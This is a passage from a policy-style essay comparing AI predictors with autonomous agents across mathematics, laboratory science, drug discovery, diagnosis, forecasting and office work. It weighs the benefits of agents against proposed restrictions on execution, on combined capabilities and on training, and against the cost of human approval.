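| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations (September) | About 10,000 agents worked at once and finished after 88 hours | Set the problem, moved agents to it and had findings passed between groups |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Developed most of the later argument and helped to formalise it | One expert supplied the starting idea and guided the work |

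The August results, from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, cost an average of $200 each. OpenAI released 377 more results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). But a single prompt can start a great deal of unattended work. Scientific American describes one, which OpenAI published after a successful proof, that instructed the model to delegate tasks to as many as 64 parallel agents and to spend at least eight hours on the problem.

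The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how its system found one that does. Staff gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. After about 100 agents solved the related Euler problem, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff later used another AI tool to collect each group's most useful findings and pass them to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes autonomous agents working under mathematicians' direction.

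People made a few large decisions, and the agents made a great many small ones. The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. If a person had needed one minute to read and forward each message, this would have taken 45,000 hours, or more than 22 years of full-time work. This method therefore required agents. Someone with a better idea and an adviser might have found a proof without them, although nobody had done so.

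The Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved in a different way. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that astonished him, and near the end it "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs six weeks, from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the proof on 16 November.

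According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, goes further and thinks that current AI could not have done it alone. That supports the case for AI as an adviser, at least for finding the central idea. But the written proof is 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. A person writing 1,000 lines every working day would need about 70 years to produce that much, so this part had to be delegated.

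An execution restriction would not necessarily have stopped any of these projects, because reading papers, exchanging messages and checking proofs inside an isolated computer system are hardly consequential actions. A combination restriction would probably have stopped the Navier–Stokes project, which ran a general and highly intelligent model for days with little supervision. It might have allowed the Riemann work until Claude began working alone for long stretches. A training restriction would probably have ruled out OpenAI's model. OpenAI's account does not give the model's training method, but the company has relied on reinforcement learning for its reasoning models since 2024.

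Mathematics is also where one would expect agents to matter most, because each attempt takes seconds or minutes and a program can check whether the final proof is correct.

### Experiments in the laboratory

In biology, people can do the physical work while agents do the rest. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation, used a system called Robin to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, *Robin*, 2025). Robin searched the literature, proposed helping certain cells in the retina clear away debris, and listed drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells. Robin then analysed the data and recommended a follow-up experiment and more drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

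Robin's language models did the reading and analysis without step-by-step approval, which saved time. But the project advanced only when a person finished an experiment, and each time, a person could have read a predictor's recommendation and approved the next step. The result is also early, since a drug that works on cells in a dish may not help patients.

Robots can take over the physical work too. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to lower the cost of making proteins outside living cells. The model designed a batch of reaction mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the test protein was 40% below the previous best.

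Whether this project needed an agent depends more on the number of rounds than on the number of mixtures. Autonomy was convenient but not necessary, because having a scientist spend a day reviewing each of the six batches would have added less than a week. Preparing 36,000 mixtures did realistically require robots, but they followed fixed instructions, and almost all of the proposals would allow a narrow machine that does this. Autonomy would matter more in a laboratory that ran short experiments one at a time.

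### Analysis and checking

As machines produce results faster, deciding whether to believe those results becomes a larger share of the remaining work. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can do much of this. Lean is ordinary software that applies the rules of logic, not an agent or a predictor. OpenAI's system took 17 hours to translate its Navier–Stokes proof into Lean. The Lean community certified the code for the Riemann hypothesis the day after Alpöge released it, by checking, among other things, that the formal statement matched the real conjecture and that the proof did not exploit a bug.

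A certificate establishes that a theorem is true without explaining why. Torres notes that Alpöge published no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Quanta Magazine reports that experts cannot make sense of his summary of the argument. If the benefit of a proof is the understanding it gives, people do not yet have most of that benefit, and a system that explains would be more useful to them than one that proves more theorems. Anthropic did more to make an earlier result understandable. That result concerned the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude raised a bound from 41.6%, which mathematicians had reached over decades, to 67.2%, and two mathematicians studied the argument and wrote a concise version for other experts.

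Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean. Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, built an agent called Kosmos that reads papers and analyses data for up to 12 hours. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener and colleagues report that independent scientists judged 79% of the statements in its reports accurate, but only 58% of those that interpreted the findings rather than reported an analysis. Readers can't tell in advance which statements are wrong, so someone has to check all the important ones. Autonomous laboratories have had the same problem. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab in California announced that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days, but other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that its automated analysis had misidentified many of them.

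A predictor that gave a reliable probability for each statement would help people decide what to check. An agent could also rerun the analysis or look for independent data, which is useful and faster, but nothing in the evidence suggests that people need an agent to check results. The same weaknesses in an agent's judgement may also affect both the original work and the check.

### From drug target to approved medicine

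Medicine adds several years of work that no computer can do. Paul, Mytelka and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, estimated the time and the chance of success at each stage for a typical new drug, starting once researchers have chosen a target, such as the protein responsible for a disease:

| Stage | Years | Chance of success | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the target | 1 | 80% | Screening |
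| Turning them into leads | 1.5 | 75% | Making and testing molecules |
| Improving the best lead | 2 | 85% | Making and testing molecules |
| Preclinical safety tests | 1 | 69% | Tests in animals |
| Phase I trial (safety) | 1.5 | 54% | Observing small groups |
| Phase II trial (first test of benefit) | 2.5 | 34% | Recruitment and the course of the disease |
| Phase III trial (large test of benefit) | 2.5 | 70% | Recruitment and the course of the disease |
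| Approval and launch | 1.5 | 91% | Regulators' review |

The four stages before trials take 5.5 years and the rest take 8. AI has so far had its clearest effect on the early stages. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The company says it had a candidate drug about 18 months after it started looking for a target, and reached a Phase I trial after about 30. Its scientists used the models as tools, choosing from ranked targets and deciding which molecules to make. The software that designs molecules does learn from rewards, scoring each molecule it generates and adjusting accordingly. This happens inside a computer, so a training restriction would forbid it only if lawmakers counted proposing a molecule as an action.

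Rentosertib's Phase II trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, enrolled 71 patients for 12 weeks. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but the groups were small and the uncertainty ranges for the two averages overlap.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has gone further, and the drug company Takeda announced in December 2025 that it had succeeded in Phase III trials. Its inventors used software from the company Schrödinger that combines machine learning with simulations of how molecules bind. Whether the drug counts as designed by AI is debatable, since the simulations rely mainly on physics, but chemists plainly directed the software. Other drugs have failed. Recursion, a company that uses AI to analyse images of cells, dropped its most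 advanced drug in May 2025 when longer-term data did not confirm an early sign of benefit.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024), a review of the whole field, found that 21 of 24 such drugs had succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate. In Phase II, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about average. AI seems to have helped chemists design safer molecules, but it has not yet been shown to help them choose targets that matter in patients.

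Better prediction could help most with that choice. On the 2010 figures, a company has to put about 8.5 drugs into Phase I trials for each one that gets approved. If a better understanding of disease raised the Phase II success rate from 34% to 50%, the company would need only 5.8. This gain depends on knowing which proteins cause which diseases and doesn't require an agent.

Trials, regulation and manufacturing limit agents as well as tools, though not completely. An agent cannot make a disease progress faster or review its own application for approval. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that any drug approved by 2030 is already in development, and that AI's contributions are unlikely to lead to approved products by then under current rules. The second conclusion could prove too pessimistic if zasocitinib counts as an AI contribution. Epoch AI also expects physical research to advance proportionally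 less than digital work. But part of the eight years is spent choosing hospitals, negotiating contracts, finding patients and preparing documents, and an agent could do much of that work.

As a rough calculation, if people using predictors can save three years before trials begin, as Insilico's timetable suggests is possible, and agents would save one more, predictors capture 75% of the time saved. If agents would also cut a year of administration from the trials, that share falls to 60%. Both figures for agents are invented, and no trial has yet measured them. The evidence does show that people can design promising drugs quickly without agents, and that agents would be faster at the paperwork and coordination.

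### Diagnosis and the labour of care

Diagnosis is mostly prediction, and MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, tested an AI predictor in ordinary practice. Developers had trained the AI on mammograms with known outcomes. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms, two read the highest-risk ones, and people decided whom to call back.

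Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it. False alarms rose from 1.4% to 1.5% of women. The extra cancers might have been harmless, so the researchers also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings. Their final report, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, gives 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the AI caused radiologists to miss more of the dangerous cancers.

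The AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. This saved labour without any delegation, since a person still looked at every image. If the AI had cleared the lower-risk images alone, radiologists would have read only the images of the roughly 8,200 women in the AI group who had two readings, for a total of about 16,400 readings. The system as tested therefore achieved about half of the possible saving. The other half would require more autonomy, though only of a narrow kind, and some cancers might be missed.

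People do not always benefit from a predictor's knowledge. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. An agent would have avoided losing this advantage, but so might training doctors to use the model, or a system like MASAI's that fits the prediction into their routine. Written cases also leave out examining the patient and finding out what is relevant.

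Diagnosis is only part of patient care. Sinsky and colleagues (2016) observed 57 American doctors, who spent 27% of the working day with patients and 49% on records and desk work. A predictor can draft a letter or summarise a record. An agent could also order tests, chase results, arrange referrals and argue with insurers. If an agent did half of the records and desk work, and doctors gave all the time saved to patients, their time with patients would rise from 27% to just over 50% of the day. Delegation is probably worth more here than at any stage of drug discovery before trials, and it requires less intelligence.

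Software, with or without agents, cannot wash a patient, change a dressing or help somebody out of bed. These tasks take up much of the staff's time in a hospital or nursing home, and automating them would require robots as well as delegation to an agent.

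## Forecasting and decision support without agents

Weather forecasting systems only need to answer questions, so they lose nothing by being unable to act. The best systems for forecasting world events, however, do some of their own research. In both fields, a forecast helps people only if they can act on it in time.

### Weather models

A traditional weather model uses the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. An AI weather model learns from decades of records how the atmosphere tends to change over several hours, then forecasts in steps of that length. Like AlphaFold, it would comply with all three restrictions.

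AI weather models are now part of routine forecasting. Google DeepMind's GenCast (Price et al., *Nature*, 2024) beat the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 97% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and time ahead. It produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. ECMWF, which supplies forecasts to national weather services, began running its own AI model operationally in February 2025. It reports gains of up to 20% on some measures and about 1,000 times less energy use per forecast. The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025 with a model that needs 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart.

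Both agencies still run their physical models. The AI models learned from historical records that scientists reconstructed with a physical model, and they usually start from an estimate of current conditions made the same way. They also have trouble with events unlike any in their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that ECMWF's physical model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than leading AI models did. NOAA's AI model improved forecasts of hurricanes' paths but was worse at predicting their strength, and NOAA got its best results by combining AI and physical forecasts. Giving the AI models more autonomy would not solve these problems. An agent might help decide where to send aircraft to take measurements, but forecasters already do this.

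### AI and expert forecasters

Forecasting elections, wars or company results involves more judgement. Researchers usually grade such forecasts with a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question,

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

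q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the true probability of an event. If that probability is 70%, reporting it gives an expected score of 0.21, while claiming the event is certain gives 0.30. Even an ideal forecaster scores badly on unpredictable questions, so a fair comparison between forecasters needs either the same questions or an adjustment for difficulty.

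The Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, ForecastBench, relies on such an adjustment. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, which often concern one-off events. But the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, on different questions.

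Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives Brier scores on market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI as of about April, which correspond to typical errors of 20 and 24 percentage points. Cassi's later result supersedes that comparison, but the company's *Not So Fast* objects that people can answer some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, from databases. A superforecaster quoted in its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. These objections are reasonable, though the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

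Two other comparisons gave people and AI the same questions. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater on 498 questions that superforecasters had already answered. The system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters scored 0.1110, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The outcomes were already known by the time of the test, and although the system was supposed to see only earlier news, about 1.65% of its search results contained later information.

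The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by having AI systems and its professional forecasters, known as Pros, predict the same events before they happen. Its head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(AI team's probability / Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team averaged −20, roughly equivalent to giving the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average of −0.26, or about 0.3% less, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual AI system.

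Both groups find it hard to beat market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the prices they were given. Some of the groups' apparent parity may therefore come from staying close to the market. On a harder set of market questions, the Bridgewater system scored 0.1258 and the market 0.1106. A combination of the two forecasts was more accurate than the market alone, so the AI contributed some information.

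AI forecasts may be most useful for questions that no market covers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A charity or a small town could not do this for every decision, but it could ask an AI for a forecast.

### Searching in a loop

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes AI systems that forecast world events, ranging from statistical models with fixed parameters to agents that research the open web. The Bridgewater system is close to the agentic end. Several agents research each question separately, choosing new searches based on earlier results, and a supervising agent searches again where they disagree. Cassi's system generates smaller questions and search terms, retrieves and filters articles, and combines forecasts from several models. The institute's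 description does not make clear whether Cassi's system searches in a loop.

Simpler systems have fallen behind. Metaculus enters its own bots, which generally do one round of research, then answer a standard prompt. The best of them came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The choice of model may explain some of this decline, since the best Metaculus bot used GPT-5.1 and many of its strongest competitors used GPT-5.4.

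Controlled tests separate the effect of the search method from that of the model. In each test below, the middle column shows a model that received the results of one or more searches and could not search again:

| Test | No search | Searches fixed in advance | Searching in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, better search service (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.1230 | 0.1174 | 0.1140 |
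| Alur and colleagues, weaker search service (Brier score) | 0.1230 | 0.1217 | 0.1182 |
| Murphy, market questions (Brier Index, higher is better) | 68.7 | 78.7 | 77.1 |
| Murphy, questions about data series (Brier Index) | 61.1 | 51.9 | 61.8 |
| Goel and colleagues (share of top answers correct) | not tested | about 16% | 31.2% |

In tests by Alur and colleagues, fixed searches provided 62% of the improvement from a search loop when using the better search service, and 28% when using the weaker one. A predictor therefore depends heavily on the quality of its documents. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) scored forecasts with the Brier Index (100 × (1 − √average Brier score)). On market questions, five searches run at once did as well as a loop. On questions about data such as share prices, they did much worse than no search, perhaps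 because the search results misled the model.

The largest loss was in *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on questions about news events in early 2026, without lists of possible answers. The model was twice as accurate with a loop as with a single search using the question's title. That is a very limited alternative, and a person choosing documents for a predictor would probably do better than this search.

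Goel and colleagues also tested whether a forecaster benefits from running continuously. GPT-5.5 tracked 330 questions through a replay of three months of news and revised its forecasts as it went. Its final accuracy was 24.8%, compared with 17.9% when it received no new articles. When they instead asked it each question afresh, one day before the answer became known, its accuracy was 31.2%, as shown in the table. People need forecasts based on recent information, but they can get them by asking again, and in this test that gave more accurate forecasts than months of continuous work.

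More searching does not always improve forecasts either. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 prediction markets at five points in each market's life. Web search improved every model's overall score but made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point. On political questions, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search but did much worse when it could search. *rTaste* (2026) asked research agents to forecast the results of experiments they had designed. Their own reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage over a model that saw only the original paper and short descriptions of the experiments.

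People would lose some accuracy on world events if they used only predictors with fixed documents, and the loss would vary widely between types of question. Most restrictions would not require them to use only such predictors. A system that searches in a loop is an agent on a strict definition, but it only reads, so a restriction on execution would hardly affect it. A person could also relay the searches. Murphy's system takes at most ten steps per attempt, so a person could do this for one important question but not for thousands.

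A training restriction could limit forecasting more. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a fairly small model that was trained as a forecasting agent by reinforcement learning and outperformed much larger models, including GPT-5.5. A training restriction might forbid this method if lawmakers counted searching as an action.

### What a forecast is worth

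A more accurate forecast has practical value only if it improves a decision. Suppose a shopkeeper can pay $10 to protect her stock from a flood that would otherwise cost her $100, and the chance of a flood is 20%. Without a forecast, she should always protect the stock, because that costs $10, while never protecting it would lose her $20 on average. With a perfect forecast, she would pay only when a flood was coming, at an expected cost of 0.2 × $10 = $2, so the forecast is worth $8 to her.

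Real forecasts are worth less. Suppose the forecast gives a warning before 90% of floods, and also on 10% of the occasions when there is no flood. The expected cost is then

0.2 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 4.6

and the forecast is worth 5.4. A forecast can also be accurate and worth nothing. The shopkeeper should protect her stock whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. If a new model gave chances between 12% and 40%, it might have an excellent Brier score, but she would do the same thing every time.

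No agent is needed if the shopkeeper can act in time. If the forecast is perfect but she manages to respond to only a fraction s of the warnings, her expected cost is

0.2 × (10s + 100(1 − s)) = 20 − 18s

At 90%, this comes to 3.8. The forecast is then worth 6.2, or 78% of its value with a machine that always responded. Below about 56%, even a perfect forecast is worth nothing to her, because she would do better to protect the stock every time.

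River floods usually leave people enough time to act on a forecast. Nearing and colleagues (2024) found that Google's AI model could forecast extreme floods five days ahead about as reliably as the leading global system could detect them on the day. Five days is enough for officials to check the forecast, move equipment and evacuate people, but they can still act too late. On 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued its highest warning for the Valencia area in the morning, but the regional government did not send an alert to people's phones until after 8 p.m. More than 220 people died. An automatic system could have sent the alert sooner, but officials could have done so too if they had followed a rule to send one whenever the agency issued its highest warning.

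Balancing a power grid can require a response within seconds. When the Spanish and Portuguese grids failed in April 2025, the collapse took less than half a minute from the first large losses of generation. Day-ahead forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine still help operators decide which power stations to keep ready. Once a failure begins, automatic equipment has to respond, but it can be narrow and follow rules engineers set in advance. A combination restriction would allow such equipment, while a strict execution restriction could forbid even the kinds that grids have used for decades.

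Cyberattacks are harder to handle with fixed rules. The security company CrowdStrike reported that in 2024, criminals who had broken into one computer took an average of 48 minutes to move to another, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. A program can disconnect a suspicious computer immediately, but disconnecting a hospital's servers could do more damage than the attack. Deciding what to disconnect may require general knowledge as well as speed, so a general agent could prevent losses that a predictor or a narrow program would not.

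### Forecasts that change the outcome

The shopkeeper's forecast does not affect the flood, but some forecasts affect what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if people think it is safe, and a 95% chance if they expect it to fail and withdraw their money. A trusted system could publish a forecast of either 5% or 95%, and either would be accurate. Both have the same expected Brier score, 0.0475, so training the system only for accuracy would not favor the forecast that makes the bank likely to survive. Other forecasts make themselves less accurate, such as a prediction of a serious epidemic that persuades people to stay at home.

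Tests of AI forecasters provide little evidence about these cases. Goel and colleagues limited FutureSim to forecasts that could not significantly change events, and Metaculus hides its Pros' forecasts during the tournament. Bengio and colleagues intend their Predictor to account for the effects of its own answers, but in the bank example two different answers would still be accurate.

In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed avoiding the problem by asking the system what would happen if nobody read its forecast. After the system answers, a random process hides the answer in, say, 1% of cases. Developers score the system only in those cases, so it has no incentive to influence its readers. In the other 99%, people read and use the answer. For the bank, the answer would be 5% as long as people would think the bank safe without seeing the forecast.

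This is often what a decision-maker wants to know. If an official learns that a flood would kill 300 people without a warning, she has good reason to issue one. But she also needs to know how many people will leave their homes afterwards, so she can prepare enough beds. If 8,000 people would leave because of the forecast, an answer that assumes nobody reads it won't count them. Similarly, telling one driver which road would be clear if nobody read the forecast is useful, but telling 10,000 drivers could jam that road. The proposal is therefore least useful when many people will respond to the same forecast. It also slows learning if developers train the system only on the hidden cases, because 99% of its answers are not scored.

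The official can recover some of this usefulness by asking conditional questions, such as how many people would leave if she issued a warning at noon. She could then compare the predicted effects of several actions before choosing one. But AI systems may be worse at these questions. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

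A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. Officials tend to issue warnings before the worst floods, so more people may die in floods with warnings than in floods without them, even though the warnings save lives. A system can adjust for the severity of the flood and other differences, but the accuracy of the adjusted forecasts is hard to measure because no one can observe what would have happened if the official had decided otherwise. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on to see its effect.

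## What delegation adds in observed work

Perplexity, an AI search company, sells one product that answers questions and another that carries out whole tasks. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) analyses the company's records from late February to late May 2026, which show the same people using both products for office work, the kind of work that Erdil and Barnett expect to account for most of AI's economic value. The corresponding authors are Jeremy Yang, at Harvard Business School, and Jerry Ma, at Perplexity, which supplied the data and has a commercial interest in the agent.

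The question-answering product, Search, finds documents and writes an answer with citations. The agent, Computer, takes a description of the result a user wants, then browses the web, writes code, creates files and uses connected services until it produces that result.

### One request, two products

People send different work to agents than to assistants, so a comparison of average sessions would mostly reflect the difference in tasks. To avoid this, the researchers looked for users who had typed the same opening request into both products, apart from punctuation or line breaks. They kept only pairs in which Computer had done something beyond research, such as running code or creating a file, and drew a random sample of 10,000 pairs from 8,357 users.

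Computer worked for 26 minutes in an average session and Search for 33 seconds. The researchers estimate that a person would need 269 minutes to finish the average task with Search and 36 minutes with Computer, so using Computer would save 87% of the time and 94% of the cost.

Nobody timed the people, though. For Computer, the researchers assumed that writing the request and reviewing the result took 10 minutes, and added the 26 minutes of machine work. For Search, they assigned a human time to each action in Computer's log: 5 minutes to run a command, 10 to edit a file and 15 to write a new one. This assumes that a person would do the job the way the agent did, so an agent that ran 20 needless commands would appear to save its user another 100 minutes.

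The researchers checked the result in two other ways. A language model that saw only the requests estimated that a person with Search would take an average of 227 minutes, fairly close to 269. The researchers also interviewed 25 active users, whose own estimates gave a median speed-up of about 25 times, compared with 7 times in the main analysis, though people who keep using a product may remember its successes best. The researchers calculated that Computer would still save time if they had overstated the manual times by any factor up to seven.

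That margin eases concerns about measurement error more than doubts about the value of agents. The 15 minutes for a new file is the time a professional would need to write it from scratch. A good question-answering model can write the contents in seconds, leaving the user to paste them in, save the file and fix whatever doesn't work. If such help cut the manual work to a seventh, the task would take about 38 minutes, almost the same as with the agent. The user would be busy for all 38 minutes, compared with 10 when delegating. Under a restriction on agents, people would still have question-answering models as well as search and their own typing, so 87% is probably too high an estimate of the time they would lose.

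The users also chose which product to use and when. Somebody who typed the same request into both may have been trying out the new product or may have turned to Computer because Search had given a poor answer. In the second case, the pairs would over-represent tasks that Search does badly. The same problem affects the finding that users showed clear dissatisfaction after 2.9% of Search's responses and 1.3% of Computer's. The researchers add that early users were disproportionately heavy users and paying subscribers.

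Users stayed involved after delegating a task. They sent an average of 5.3 messages per Computer session, compared with 2.8 per Search session. In sessions with several messages, about a quarter of the follow-ups to each product asked it to revise or verify something. The ratio of Computer's working time to Search's was smallest in science and education. The researchers suggest that a Search answer is often enough in these fields because people want a concept explained.

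### What people attempt with an agent

Besides working faster, people used Computer for different kinds of work than Search. In a sample of 8,000 people who used both products, 59% of Computer requests fell outside the user's main occupation, compared with 50% of Search requests. In another sample, half of Computer requests were to create something new, such as a report, a design or a program, compared with 26% of Search requests. About 23% of Computer requests involved at least one detailed occupational task that never appeared in the same users' Search requests. Most of these tasks were in software development, writing manuals and drawing charts.

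Fewer than 1% of Computer requests involved a broad type of work that was missing from the Search requests. People had already been using Search to ask about websites and data, and the agent produced the website or chart for them.

Comparing completion times would miss the benefit of these extra tasks. If someone does a task when it takes 36 minutes but would not if it took 269, the task is worth between 36 and 269 minutes of their time, so counting it as a saving of 233 minutes would exaggerate the gain. The researchers could not observe what any task was worth. Some of the tasks may also have moved to Computer from another product, such as a chart that someone would otherwise have made in a spreadsheet.

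People who started using Computer made about one more Search request a day than similar people who did not. For these users, at least, the agent complemented the assistant instead of replacing it, and some of the assistant's value may depend on also having the agent.

### A cost per task and a cost per step

The study explains when delegation pays with a simple model. A task has s steps, such as looking something up, running a calculation or writing a paragraph. The cost of completing it is

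cost = f + m × s

where f is a fixed cost for the task and m is the cost of each step. An agent has the higher fixed cost, because the user has to describe the job fully and check the result. It has the lower cost per step, because the user no longer has to read each answer, decide what to do next and do it. The two cost the same when

s = (f for the agent − f for the assistant) / (m for the assistant − m for the agent)

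and the agent is cheaper for anything longer.

Suppose each step takes 3 minutes with an assistant and half a minute with an agent, but the agent also requires a fixed 15 minutes for instructions and checking. The assistant's fixed time is small enough to ignore. The agent saves 2.5 minutes per step, so it breaks even at 6 steps, when both take 18 minutes. A task of 60 steps takes 180 minutes with the assistant and 45 with the agent. These times per step are close to the study's averages of 2.66 and 0.46 minutes, which rest on the same assumed human times as before. The fixed time is harder to measure. Users typed about 46% more text in a typical Computer session than in the matching Search session, but this doesn't include the effort of checking.

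The model fits the results of a small user study, *Delegating or Doing?* (2026). People managed a website's content by clicking through its menus, by asking a built-in agent, or both. Delegating saved them effort, but they did not finish significantly faster. The tasks were to create, read, update or delete entries, which take few steps, so any saving per step had little chance to add up. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how much they delegated. Riskier operations, such as deletion, had no clear effect on how much people delegated.

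### The price of approval

An execution restriction would add a cost to some or all of the agent's steps. If a person needs 2 minutes to approve each one, the agent's cost per step rises from 0.5 minutes to 2.5, and most of its advantage disappears:

| Steps in the task | Assistant | Agent, no approvals | Agent, every step approved | Agent, one step in ten approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 min | 18 min | 30 min | 19 min |
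| 30 | 90 min | 30 min | 90 min | 36 min |
| 60 | 180 min | 45 min | 165 min | 57 min |

Approving every step moves the break-even point from 6 steps to 30 and reduces the saving on a 60-step task from 135 minutes to 15. If each approval took 2.25 minutes, that saving would be zero. If only one step in ten were consequential enough to need approval, the user would still save 123 minutes.

Perplexity's data suggest that many steps in present-day office work would not count as consequential. Only 7.9% of the matched Computer sessions used a connected outside service, such as an email account or a company database. This is not a complete count of actions with outside effects, because an agent can also act through a web browser, but much of the work apparently consisted of research, code and documents that nobody else saw until the user passed them on. Computer paused at least once to ask for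 approval in 24.2% of the sessions, so the reported savings are for an agent that sometimes waits for permission.

The table measures how long the task takes, which understates the benefit to a user who can do other work during the 30 minutes the agent spends on the 60 steps. The task takes 15 minutes of the user's attention if no step needs approval, 135 if every step does, and 180 with the assistant.

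Attention is already scarce where people use agents most. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees produced more as they adopted the tools. Even those in non-technical jobs would have needed half of their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they built tools to monitor the work instead of reading it all. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions there came from agents waiting for a person. Gwern predicted this bottleneck, and it exists without any rule requiring approval. If a rule made employees read all of the output before it took effect, they would have half a week left for everything else, although they could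 run fewer agents on more valuable work.

Anthropic sells these agents and its staff are unusually good at using them, so other companies may see smaller gains. Those companies may also reach the limit on attention later, because they run fewer agents per person.

### What assistants achieve in experiments

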